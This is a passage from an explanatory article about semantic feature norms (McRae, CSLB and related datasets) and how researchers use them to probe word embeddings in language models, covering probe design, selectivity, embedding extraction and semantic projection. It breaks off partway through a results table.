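# Semantic feature norms as concept vocabularies for probing neural networks

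## What are semantic feature norms and how are they made?

Semantic feature norms, also called property norms, are datasets of the properties that people list when they describe everyday things. A psychologist shows participants a word such as *turtle* and asks for its characteristics. One person might write that a turtle has a shell, swims and lays eggs, and another that it is green and slow. Psychologists collect answers from about thirty people per word for several hundred words and compile them into a large table, with a row for each thing and a column for each property. They made these tables to study memory, categories and the loss of word knowledge after brain damage. Neural network researchers now also use them to compare what a model has learned about things with how people describe them.

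### The property-listing task

The task took its familiar form in *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975), a study of why people regard a chair as a better example of furniture than a radio. Rosch and Mervis adopted Wittgenstein's suggestion that the members of a category resemble one another as relatives do, each sharing something with some of the others, with little or nothing common to all. Most earlier theories held that anything with a category's defining properties was a member, and that all members were equal.

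To test this, they needed lists of properties. They gave 400 psychology students six pages each, with one object's name at the top of each page, and allowed ninety seconds per page. The 120 objects came from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), and twenty students described each one. The instructions used bicycles and dogs as examples and warned against free association. If bicycles reminded a student of their father, for instance, the student should not write *father*.

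Two judges then went through the lists and removed attributes that were plainly false. Where students had listed an attribute for one object but overlooked it for another that plainly had it, the judges added it to the second object. An attribute's score was the number of category members that had it, and an object's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. Objects with high sums tended to be the ones that other people had rated as good examples of the category. In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all twenty members, and in the other two none was. Rosch and Mervis were cautious about treating the lists as a picture of the mind, and conceded that separate attributes of this sort "may be an analytic myth".

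### Why people who study networks want such a list

A neural network that handles language represents each word by an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from text. Older systems such as word2vec use static embeddings, which are the same wherever the word appears, while current language models use contextual embeddings, which depend on the sentence. The reason to expect embeddings to capture something about meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which Fernandino and Conant (2023), in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, summarize as the idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar linguistic contexts. *Swan* and *goose* therefore end up with similar embeddings. But the individual numbers are not labeled, and the similarity of the two embeddings doesn't show what the two birds have in common.

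Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model's embeddings encode a property, such as whether a thing has feathers. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the model's frozen embeddings. If it does well on words that were not in its training data, the embeddings contain information that can be used to recover the property.

A researcher who invents a list of properties to test will include only those that came to mind, and may well pick ones the model is likely to have. Feature norms provide a list made by people who weren't thinking about a neural network. The list is in ordinary words, covers hundreds of things, and records how many people thought of each entry. Fernandino and Conant say features of this kind reflect what people intuitively believe to be most defining about a word's meaning.

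The borrowing has made the vocabulary confusing. The word *concept* was already ambiguous. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists each mean something different by it, which is partly why Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) brought together 52 scholars to define 17 terms in *What we mean when we say semantic*. In the norms, a concept is the thing that people describe, such as *dog*, and a feature is a property that they list for it, such as *has fur*. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, often call the property a concept, so one who reports finding the concept of fur in a model has found what a psychologist would call a feature. Many of them also use "feature" for a direction or a pattern of activations inside the network.

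### The McRae norms

In 2005, the psychologist Ken McRae and three colleagues published norms for 541 living and nonliving things, and most later work builds on this set. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) describes how the 2005 norms were collected. About 725 people took part, in three phases and at different institutions. Each received a booklet of 20 to 24 nouns with ten blank lines per noun, and thirty people described each noun.

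Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019) reused and reprinted the instructions in *English semantic feature production norms*. Participants read that a feature could concern how a thing looks, sounds, smells, feels or tastes, what it is made of, what it is for and where it comes from. They were asked to work fairly quickly but to give at least a few features for each word. A model answer for *duck* had sixteen entries, including *is a bird*, *quacks*, *has webbed feet*, *hunted by people* and *is edible*. This example probably shaped the answers as much as the instructions did. It showed people a format of short phrases, most of them starting with a verb, and its inclusion of both *lives in ponds* and *lives in water* showed that near-repetition was welcome.

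People given such instructions write whatever stands out, which may not always be true. Reuter (2024), in *Salient semantics*, points out that *attacks humans* is a highly salient feature of sharks, even though hardly any sharks attack humans. Almost nobody would list having a kidney as a feature of humans, though all humans have one, because it doesn't distinguish humans from other animals.

McRae's team then edited the answers. When an answer held more than one piece of information, they recorded each piece separately, as Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*. For example, *has four wheels* implies *has wheels*, so the team recorded both. They split *is green or red* into *is green* and *is red*. They kept a feature in a concept's list only if at least five of the thirty people had produced it. The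 finished table has 2,526 different features.

### From thirty answers to one row: the CSLB norms

Devereux and colleagues, at Cambridge, collected norms on a larger scale. They selected most of McRae's concepts, leaving out those that Britons would not know (*chickadee*, *caribou*), and added others. They did this partly because *dandelion* was the only flower in the McRae norms, which made *is a flower* look like a property unique to dandelions. The new list added *buttercup*, *daisy*, *sunflower* and *pansy*. The first release covers 638 of the 866 concepts the team selected.

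123 native speakers of British English took part from home through a website. Each session lasted about an hour and covered thirty concepts, and some people did as many as eleven sessions. For each feature, the participant picked a relation word from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or a row of dots for anything else) and then typed the rest. The team asked for at least five features per concept, and thirty people described each concept.

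Software did the first part of the editing. It put the thirty people's answers for a concept into one list and removed adverbs such as *really* and *very*. It split words into stems and endings, so that *wings* became *wing* plus *s*, and applied McRae's splitting rule, which adds *has a neck* when someone writes *has a long neck*. Then it merged identical entries, keeping a record of who had written each one.

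Devereux and colleagues print part of the result for *turtle*, which is still rough at this stage. It lists *has a shell* with 23 mentions, *swims* with 18 and *is green* with 8. But it also lists *does lay*, with 16 mentions, because the splitting rule cut *lays eggs* in two. Another entry, *does have*, got five mentions, four of them from the same person, who evidently chose *does* from the menu and then typed *have* and the rest. People then deleted fragments, corrected spelling and wrong relation words, finished the splitting and merged synonyms.

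The table below shows the team's rules applied to some of the printed turtle entries. The printed list is only a sample, so counts in the finished norms may be higher.

| Entry after the automatic stage | Mentions | Result of the hand editing |
|---|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 | Stays |
| does have a hard shell | 2 | Becomes *has a hard shell*, and adds two people to *has a shell*, making 25 |
| does lay | 16 | Goes, as a fragment |
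| does lay eggs | 9 | Stays, and gains the three people who wrote that turtles lay eggs on the beach, making 12 |
| is endangered, under two different relation words | 4 and 2 | One feature with 6 people |
| has a tail; has a little tail | 4 and 1 | *Has a tail*, with 5 people |
| is a reptile | 10 | Stays, with a tag that marks it as a category name |
| is cold-blooded | 1 | Drops out, because the norms keep only features from two people or more |

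The rows on endangerment and tails show that editing can determine which properties a concept is given. With McRae's threshold of five, a turtle would have neither property before the merger and both after it.

Deciding which phrases are synonyms takes judgement, and the team used a rule of thumb. If different people use different phrases for the same concept, and few people use both, the phrases probably express one idea. For example, participants described things as *made of cloth*, *made of material* and *made of fabric*, but hardly anyone used two of these for the same concept, so the team merged them. Phrases that the same people often list together are more likely to differ in meaning.

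In the last stage, the editors compared concepts with each other, sorting all features by keyword and making the wording uniform. A column is of little use if half the archers' equipment is listed under *is used in archery* and half under *is used by archers*. The editors also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that usually compares words by the documents they occur in, to compare features by the concepts for which people had listed them. They compressed the table to fifty dimensions and looked for pairs of features with very similar profiles, even if they seldom occurred together. One such pair, *is absorbent* and *does absorb*, became a candidate for merging.

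In the finished norms, *turtle* is a row of numbers: 25 under *has a shell*, 12 under *lays eggs*, 6 under *is endangered*, and zero under *has wheels* and nearly everything else. The procedure has no step like Rosch and Mervis's, in which judges credited objects with attributes that students had overlooked, so a zero means only that too few people mentioned the property. The team also published the raw wordings behind each label, so a researcher can see that *lives in the ocean* and *is marine* were both merged into *lives in the sea*, and can undo the merger.

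### Counting and sorting features

Each cell gives the feature's production frequency, the number of participants who listed that feature for that concept. *Let's Not Miss the Forest for the Trees* notes that researchers commonly treat this number as a measure of how salient the feature is, and that time limits and cut-offs keep any feature list from being exhaustive.

Other statistics are calculated from the columns. A feature is distinctive if people listed it for only one or two concepts in the norms, and shared if they listed it for three or more. Antal and de Almeida define a graded measure of distinctiveness as 1 divided by the number of concepts that have the feature, so a feature of four concepts scores 0.25. Cue validity is the feature's production frequency for one concept divided by its total production frequency over all concepts. If 20 people list *barks* for *dog*, 5 list it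 for *seal*, and nobody lists it elsewhere, its cue validity for *dog* is 0.8. All of these statistics depend on which concepts are in the set, as the dandelion example showed.

Rows can be compared too. The standard measure of similarity between two concepts A and B is the cosine of their rows,

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the counts for feature i. It is 0 if the two concepts have no feature in common and 1 if their counts are in exactly the same proportions.

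Researchers also sort features by content. The most important division is between taxonomic features, which name a category that the concept belongs to (*is a reptile*), and attributive features, which include everything else, such as colours, parts, uses and habitats. Many psychologists do not regard taxonomic features as true features. Devereux and colleagues keep them in the CSLB files with a tag but exclude them from every statistic they report. *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* describes a finer scheme for the McRae norms, with nine types besides the taxonomic labels. Seven are perceptual (colour, visible parts and surfaces, visible motion, smell, taste, touch and sound), one is functional (how people interact with the thing), and one is encyclopedic (all other features, such as where an animal lives).

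### How far the two sets agree

The McRae and CSLB norms share 415 concepts, so comparing them directly tests whether a second team with different participants gets the same table. Devereux and colleagues made this comparison, using a cut-off of five for both sets and leaving out taxonomic features.

| Average per concept | McRae | CSLB | Correlation across concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 12.2 | 14.4 | .35 |
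| Shared features | 8.2 | 11.0 | .51 |
| Distinctive features | 4.1 | 3.4 | .50 |
| Mean distinctiveness | .35 | .26 | .63 |

They call the two sets highly correlated. That seems too strong for the first row, where a correlation of .35 means that the number of features a concept has in one set accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. The similarities between concepts agree better, with a rank correlation of .624 between the two sets' cosines for all pairs of concepts. McRae's norms have 446 shared features and the CSLB norms have 598, and 341 of these are the same in both sets.

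Some of the gap has little to do with the participants. In each of the ten largest categories, concepts from the same category resemble each other more in the CSLB norms than in McRae's. Devereux and colleagues suggest this is because they made sure that nearly every concept had close relatives in the set, and because their software caught more synonyms, which left fewer falsely distinctive features. So the broad picture (which animals are alike, which tools are alike) stays fairly similar when a different team collects the norms. Whether a particular feature is listed for a particular concept is much less reliable, so a probe trained on that feature's column is learning from uncertain labels.

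### Verbs, single words and pictures

The McRae and CSLB norms cover only concrete objects. Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, extended the method to actions and events. Their 456 words are 169 nouns for objects, 71 nouns for events and 216 verbs. Participants saw *the blink* or *to blink*, so they knew whether the noun or the verb was meant. The 280 participants, students at Wisconsin, were divided into groups of twenty, and each group had its own list of 30 to 40 words. The instructions were more demanding than McRae's. Students had to give features that would identify the word uniquely even among similar words, which must have favoured distinctive features.

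Three native speakers then had to agree unanimously before the team split a compound or merged two synonyms. Vinson and Vigliocco also used a different cut-off, discarding any feature with fewer than nine mentions across all 456 words. A feature could therefore stay if just one person had listed it for each of nine words. That left 1,029 features. They classed 22.2 percent as visual, 19.7 percent as perceptual in some other sense, 26.5 percent as functional and 12.0 percent as motoric (how a thing moves or how one handles it). The 37.6 percent labelled "other" included both encyclopedic facts and taxonomic features. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some features fell under two headings.

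Buchanan and colleagues compiled the largest collection in English, which covers 4,436 concepts. They gathered features for 1,914 new words and combined them with their own earlier norms, McRae's, and Vinson and Vigliocco's. About 70 percent of the concepts are nouns, and most of the others are adjectives and verbs. They got this coverage by treating each word of an answer as a separate feature and reducing it to its root, so *four legs* becomes *four* and *leg*. This makes the lists easy to compare by machine, but it no longer distinguishes the *four* of a chair's legs from the *four* of a car's wheels. They kept a feature if at least 16 percent of participants had listed it, which is close to McRae's threshold of five in thirty, or if it was among the top five for its word.

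In their data, agreement between norms also depends on this kind of processing. For words that occur in more than one source, the average cosine between the McRae list and the Vinson and Vigliocco list is .72 with words reduced to their roots and .45 without. Buchanan and colleagues caution, as McRae did, against treating such norms as an exact copy of a concept in memory.

In all these studies people responded to words. Antal and de Almeida instead used pictures, the 260 black-and-white line drawings that Snodgrass and Vanderwart published in 1980 and that psychologists have relied on ever since. They recruited 100 people online and showed each of them every drawing. For each drawing, participants typed the object's name, then a general category for it, then the first three features that came to mind, using one word per answer. This produced 78,000 feature responses. Because the category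 has its own question, taxonomic answers need not be mixed with the other features, as they are when people list features freely.

The design answers several complaints about the older norms. Antal and de Almeida object to relation menus because they can push people into unnatural phrases, such as *does make choice*, which the CSLB norms list as a feature of *menu*. They also object to the splitting rules, and reduce *long-necked* to *neck*. Both methods distort what people mean when they call a giraffe long-necked. The splitting rule records them as saying that it has a neck, when their point was the neck's length, and the reduction drops the length. An earlier picture-based set, from *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, is much bigger, with 995 objects and 5,520 features. But many of its pictures show objects in a setting, and people shown a basket full of toys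 mostly described the toys.

On the 157 objects that these two sets share with McRae's and the CSLB norms, the line drawings produced an average of 3.0 distinctive features per object, compared with 6.9 for McRae's and 6.3 for the CSLB norms. Antal and de Almeida think that pictures draw people towards general visual properties, and 71 percent of the features in their norms are visual. They acknowledge that the limit of three answers may also have lowered the number, since distinctive properties may come to mind fourth or fifth. The comparison is also uneven because they applied a cut-off of five people to every set, which is 5 percent of their own participants but 17 percent of McRae's.

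### Ratings instead of lists

In another kind of dataset, researchers set the features in advance instead of asking participants to list them. In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (2016), Binder, Conant and colleagues defined about 65 dimensions of experience, covering the senses, movement, space, time, causation, social life, emotion and drives. They had people rate a large set of nouns, verbs and adjectives on each dimension. For *turtle*, for example, participants rated how far it is something that has a characteristic colour, moves slowly, could be recognized by touch or makes one afraid. Binder and colleagues chose these dimensions because each probably corresponds to brain processing that physiologists or brain imaging can distinguish.

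They gave up free listing because of an old problem with features, which is that each one is itself a concept that people have to learn. *Has wings* is supposed to help explain what a bird is, but a wing has features of its own, and those have features in turn. No part of the brain is set aside for feathers or beaks. A search for the basic components of meaning therefore has to go further than listed features.

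That objection matters less to someone who wants to describe a network in everyday terms, and the two kinds of data have different uses. Rating norms give every word a score on every dimension, and they work for abstract words, whose properties people find hard to list. But the investigator fixes the dimensions in advance, as Fernandino and Conant point out, and no combination of Binder's 65 scores amounts to *has a shell* or *lays eggs*. Feature norms contain thousands of such specific properties, but their tables are very sparse. A typical concept in the McRae norms has a dozen or so of the 2,526 features, so more than 99 percent of its row is zero.

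## How is a table of norms turned into a probe?

A researcher can treat each feature column of a norms table as a separate classification problem, training a simple classifier to predict from a concept's embedding whether people listed that feature for the concept. Lucy and Gauthier (2017) did this with the McRae and CSLB norms in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* They tested static embeddings from word2vec and from GloVe, which learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. Later work has kept the main steps.

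### The recipe

Lucy and Gauthier first removed concepts with ambiguous names, because a static embedding for a word like *tank* blends the military vehicle with the water container, while the norms describe the two separately. After this and a few other exclusions, they had 515 McRae concepts and 597 CSLB concepts. They then kept only the features that belong to at least five concepts, since a classifier can't learn much from one or two examples. This left 267 of the 2,526 McRae features and 775 of the 2,725 CSLB features. It also removed all distinctive features, which are the ones that tell similar things apart.

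For each remaining feature, every concept gets a label, which is 1 if the norms list the feature for it and 0 if they don't. The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the concept's embedding x by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts only the weights w. The embeddings stay frozen, because otherwise training could write the feature into them.

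The main danger is overfitting. Commonly used GloVe embeddings have 300 numbers each, and most features have only a handful of positive concepts, so many sets of weights will separate those few from the rest by chance. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) looked for directions in GloVe that would reproduce people's ratings of a property, such as how dangerous different animals are, usually for about fifty words at a time. They found a perfect fit in every case, even after they scrambled the ratings.

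Lucy and Gauthier therefore penalized large weights. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and a larger λ makes it harder for the probe to exploit quirks of single concepts. Each feature has its own λ. To choose it, they left out one concept at a time, trained on the others and predicted the missing label. They picked the λ that maximized

L(λ) = (1/n₊) Σ log p₋ⱼ(yⱼ = 1) + (1/n₋) Σ log p₋ₖ(yₖ = 0).

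The first sum runs over the n₊ concepts that have the feature and the second over the n₋ concepts that lack it. The subscript in p₋ⱼ means that the probability comes from a probe trained without concept j.

Dividing each sum by its own number of concepts stops the many negatives from outweighing the few positives. If 28 of 541 concepts have a feature, one positive concept counts as much as about eighteen negative ones. A useless probe that gives every concept a probability of 5.2 percent, the feature's overall rate, scores −3.01 on this measure, while one that gives every concept 50 percent scores −1.39. An ordinary average over all concepts would favour the first probe (−0.20 against −0.69), even though it gives the positives a low probability. The balanced measure is used only to choose λ, not to train the probe.

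The last step is to test the probe on concepts it was not trained on. Lucy and Gauthier don't mention holding any back for their final scores, so those scores may be too high. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) divided the concepts into five parts with the same share of positives in each. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. They ran the whole procedure twice and averaged the results. A feature with fewer than five positive concepts would leave some parts with none, which is another reason for the minimum. Their table was an enlarged version of McRae's, with labels from the language model GPT-4o for 278 features across 1,854 concepts.

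Some researchers predict production frequency instead of a 0 or 1. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, give the example of *cat*, whose row in the McRae norms has 22 for *has fur*, 21 for *an animal*, 17 for *a pet* and 0 for *has wheels*. Linear regression then replaces logistic regression, and training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the count. This preserves the fact that people think of a cat's fur more readily than of its being a pet. But it also changes what the probe tests, since a feature with a low count may be true but not very interesting.

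### Scoring a probe

According to Oneata and colleagues, 28 of the 541 McRae concepts have the feature *tastes good*. Anyone who predicted "no" for every concept would be right 94.8 percent of the time without knowing anything about food, so accuracy is a poor measure. The F1 score combines two better ones. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of the real positives that it finds, and

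F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table compares three strategies that ignore the embeddings with an imaginary probe that picks out thirty concepts, twenty of them correctly.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 94.8% | none | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 5.2% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "Yes" at random for 5.2% of concepts | 90.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
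| Imaginary probe | 96.7% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The hypothetical probe is barely more accurate than always answering "no", but its F1 is far higher. F1 still needs a baseline, because the expected score from guessing rises with the number of positives. In the enlarged table, 335 of the 1,854 concepts have the feature *tastes good*, and guessing "yes" at that rate gives an F1 of about 0.18 instead of 0.05.

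A high score may also come from the probe's own capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech in a sentence, out of 45 possible tags, from the embeddings of ELMo, an early contextual model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

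A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network did nearly as well on the meaningless control task, which is a strong argument for keeping probes linear. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

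*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity this way, although control tasks drew criticism early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags can make the task relatively trivial, since the best strategy is to memorize the known words and guess the most common tag for the others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the embeddings.

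Probes built from feature norms mostly don't need a control task because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, random labels learned for one set of words don't carry over to other words. If a researcher marked 28 concepts at random, a probe trained on those labels would do no better than chance on held-out concepts. Instead of training a control probe, Oneata and colleagues subtract the F1 expected from guessing at the feature's base rate. The imaginary probe's selectivity would be 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64. A trained control does matter when the same concept appears in both the training and the test data (*apple* in two different sentences, for instance), because the probe can then score well by recognizing the word.

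Positive selectivity doesn't show that a model learned anything about a feature. Oneata and colleagues also ran photographs of the concepts through SigLIP, an image model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Probes on the resulting embeddings still had an average selectivity of 15.4 points (on a scale where a perfect F1 is 100), compared with 50.1 for the trained model, presumably because even a random network preserves some information about colour and texture. Selectivity also doesn't show whether a probe for *tastes good* detects tastiness or just whether something is food.

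### Getting one embedding per word

Static embeddings need no preparation. For a contextual model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the model gives a word a separate embedding for each token, at every layer and in every sentence. The researcher has to reduce these to a single list of numbers per concept. Oneata and colleagues published their failed attempts to do this with Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and these varied widely.

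| Source of Gemma's embedding for a word | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Word alone, input layer | 18.8 |
| Word alone with a space before it, input layer | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences, layer 1, average of the word's tokens | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences, last layer, average of the word's tokens | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences, last layer, final token only | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences, layers 9 to 18 averaged, final token only | 49.8 |

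GloVe, a far simpler system, scored 39.1 on the same test. Gemma does either much worse or clearly better than GloVe, depending on the extraction method.

The first jump comes from how the tokenizer splits text. It breaks *aardvark* into *aard* and *vark*, but it uses a different token for *aard* when a space comes before it, as in the middle of a sentence. A word fed in by itself therefore starts with a token that rarely begins a word in the model's training text. Using the final token's embedding helps because Gemma processes text from left to right. The embedding at *aard* can't include information from *vark*, so only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole word.

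For DeBERTa, a model that processes the whole sentence at once, Oneata and colleagues averaged over all of the word's tokens. The choice of layer affected selectivity, which was 31.4 with the last layer and 45.5 with an average of layers 0 to 6.

Averaging over sentences evens out the peculiarities of each one, but more sentences do not always help. For Gemma, using the last layer and all tokens, selectivity was 44.4 with fifty sentences and 44.9 with ten. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, so they might mention the features that the probe should find. A sentence about how sour lemons are, for example, would put sourness into the embedding of *lemon*. When the team told GPT-4o to avoid each concept's known features, selectivity fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so such leaks explain little of the score.

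Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared extraction methods more systematically, in ten models. They predicted 58 measures of words, such as how pleasant people rate a word or how fast people recognize it, instead of listed features. They took each word's embedding from the word alone, from the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over fifty sentences from a large text corpus. Adding context improved the prediction of every measure, with a median gain of 0.112 in selectivity, and the fifty sentences did better than the fixed question. The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model. The last layer was not the best for any measure in any model.

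That last result depends partly on how selectivity is defined. Selectivity is the probe's R², the share of the variation in a measure that it explains, minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled values. R² is negative when a probe overfits so badly that predicting the average for every word would be more accurate. For the shuffled values it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and subtracting a negative number raises the score, so a layer can gain selectivity because probes overfit badly there. This weakens the case against late layers in the five models that resemble BERT, an early and much-studied contextual model. The last fifth of their layers contains 7 percent of the best layers by selectivity but 30 percent by plain R².

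### Predicting the whole row at once

Things with feathers usually have beaks and lay eggs, so data about one of these features could help predict the others. Separate probes don't use these correlations. Făgărășan and colleagues instead learned a single mapping from a word's embedding to its complete row in the norms. They used partial least squares regression, which finds a small number of dimensions (they chose fifty) along which the embeddings and the rows vary together as much as possible. It then predicts the row from a word's position on those dimensions.

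They trained the mapping on 400 McRae concepts, predicted rows for another 138, and checked whether each concept's real row was among the twenty rows most similar to the predicted one. It was for 44 to 50 percent of the test concepts, depending on the embeddings, compared with 3.7 percent by chance. The real row ranked first for fewer than 4 percent. They also ranked all features by their predicted values and computed the mean average precision, which is 1 if every listed feature comes ahead of every unlisted one. The best score was 0.37. The mapping can never predict the 18.8 percent of features that belong to none of the training concepts, which partly limits this score.

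For *sparrow*, the top predictions were *a bird*, *flies*, *has feathers*, *has a beak* and *has wings*. The predicted row for *jar* was most similar to the rows for *bucket*, *strainer*, *pot* and *spatula*. Făgărășan and colleagues suggest that the table has too few features distinguishing such objects for the mapping to learn that a jar usually has a lid and a bucket doesn't.

The mapping, unlike a set of separate probes, gives any word with an embedding a full feature profile, which researchers can use like a row of the norms. To test the profiles, Făgărășan and colleagues predicted rows for 485 nouns, none of them McRae concepts, and compared the similarities between rows with people's ratings of 1,288 pairs of these nouns. The correlation was 0.71, a little below the 0.75 for the original word2vec embeddings. The method also produces profiles for words that none of the features fit,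 such as *love*, whose top predicted features were *an animal*, *made of metal* and *is sharp*.

It is hard to know what counts as a good score for such a mapping, but Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) provided some reference points in *Prediction is not Explanation*, using embeddings from BERT's input layer. Comparing the ten highest-ranked features for each held-out McRae concept with the listed ones gave an F1 of 0.25. When they used the McRae rows themselves as input, so that it contained the answer, the F1 rose only to 0.27. When they gave every concept random features, the F1 was still 0.10. They also found that earlier studies had overfitted by using 50 to 300 shared dimensions, when 25 was best for the McRae norms.

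Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such mappings recover which concepts resemble each other rather than which features the concepts have. Similarity alone can predict features to a modest extent. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) passes feature values from known concepts to unknown ones according to how similar their embeddings are, without training a probe. For the language model it introduces, the predicted values have a rank correlation of 0.205 with McRae's.

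But the low ceiling in these experiments is largely due to the table of norms. In the McRae norms, 67 percent of the features belong to only one concept, so no method can learn them from other concepts. Separate probes for features shared by five or more concepts avoid this problem, so the conclusion applies only partly to them.

### Placing features among the words

*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) goes in the opposite direction and gives each feature its own embedding in the word space. It adapts word2vec, which learns to predict the words that occur near a given word, by replacing those neighbours with the features listed for the word. The word embeddings x come from GloVe and stay fixed. Training adjusts each feature's embedding v so that σ(v · x) is high for words that have the feature in the norms and low for randomly drawn word-feature pairs.

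This is the same formula as the separate probe's, with v in place of the weights, so the two methods differ mainly in how researchers use the result. Because features and words share a space, a researcher can rank all the features for any word by cosine, or build a word's vector from its features. Derby and colleagues suggest placing *unicorn* by averaging the features of a horse with *is white*, *has a horn* and *is fantastical*. They tested this idea on held-out concepts by averaging each concept's listed features. The right word was among the twenty nearest to the average for 61 percent of the McRae concepts and 76 percent of the CSLB concepts.

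To test the feature rankings, Derby and colleagues took as many top-ranked features for each concept as the norms list and counted how many matched. On held-out concepts, 35.3 percent matched for McRae and 44.3 percent for CSLB, a small improvement over the 33.0 and 40.7 percent for the better of two partial least squares models. On the training concepts about 90 percent matched, so the method memorizes far more than it generalizes. Derby and colleagues note that many of the mismatches were reasonable, since the norms are incomplete. Others were not. For example, the top ten features for *dragon* included both *is big* and *is small*.

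### Drawing a line between opposites

All of these methods learn from the norms. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, needed no training data. To place animals on a scale of size, they subtracted the embedding of *small* from that of *large*, which gives a direction in the space, and measured how far along it each animal lies. For a more stable result they used three words for each end (*large*, *big*, *huge* and *small*, *little*, *tiny*) and averaged the nine possible differences. If d is the average, the score of a word with embedding x is

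score = (x · d) / ‖d‖.

*Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports how well the nine lines for a scale agree. The average cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.533, or an angle of 57 degrees, so the line from a single pair of opposites is a rough guide to the scale. Lines from different scales were close to perpendicular.

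They evaluated the method on 52 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by danger or clothing by wealth, and had 25 people rate the items for each combination. The median correlation between the GloVe scores and the ratings was 0.47, or 0.52 after correcting for noise in the ratings. For a typical combination, the scores put 65 percent of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement was statistically significant on both measures for 32 of the 52 combinations. The correlation ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost.

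Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, the median correlation fell to 0.06. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which applies similar lines to models that combine images and text, offers an explanation: almost all embeddings share a large component, and subtracting the opposite word cancels it.

Semantic projection uses human ratings only for evaluation, so it can't overfit to them. It also measures the degree of a feature, while a 0/1 probe gives only a yes or no, and the same line for size works for animals and for mythological creatures. But it requires a feature with an opposite, such as *dangerous*. Most features people list in norms, such as *has a shell* and *lays eggs*, don't have one.

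Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) projects 301 tokens onto 28 scales and checks the positions against a survey. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for 360 words and 32 scales, with ten pairs of opposites for each scale. It uses the internal activations of two Llama models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters.

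Opposites and human ratings also work well together. On the data from Grand and colleagues, Erk and Apidianaki measured how often a method puts two words in the right order. In GloVe, the opposites alone were right 64 percent of the time, and a direction fitted only to ratings was right 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Keeping the fitted direction close to the line between the opposites raised its accuracy only to 65 percent. The best method also added the opposites to the rated words, with extreme ratings, and reached 80 percent. It beat the opposites alone in all fifty combinations they tested, and helped most where the opposites had failed. With BERT the combined method reached only 71 percent. The choice of layers may explain this lower score, because Erk and Apidianaki averaged BERT's top four layers, and in the related model DeBERTa the lower layers worked much better.

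## Which features can be read from a model's word vectors?

Early probes used static embeddings and recovered the category of the thing a word names much better than its colour, size or shape. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, measured this difference on the McRae norms. They kept only features that belong to at least 25 concepts, so each probe had a fair number of examples. They also dropped attributive features that amount to a category, such as *has feathers*, which picks out the birds, and *lives in water*, which picks out the fish. That left seven taxonomic and thirteen attributive features. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier on four fifths of the concepts and tested it on the rest.

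The table gives F1 scores for nine of the twenty features. The last column is for a variant of word2vec that learns from the words grammatically linked to a noun, such as a verb that takes the noun as its object, instead of the words near it.

| Feature | word2vec | GloVe | Dependency word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
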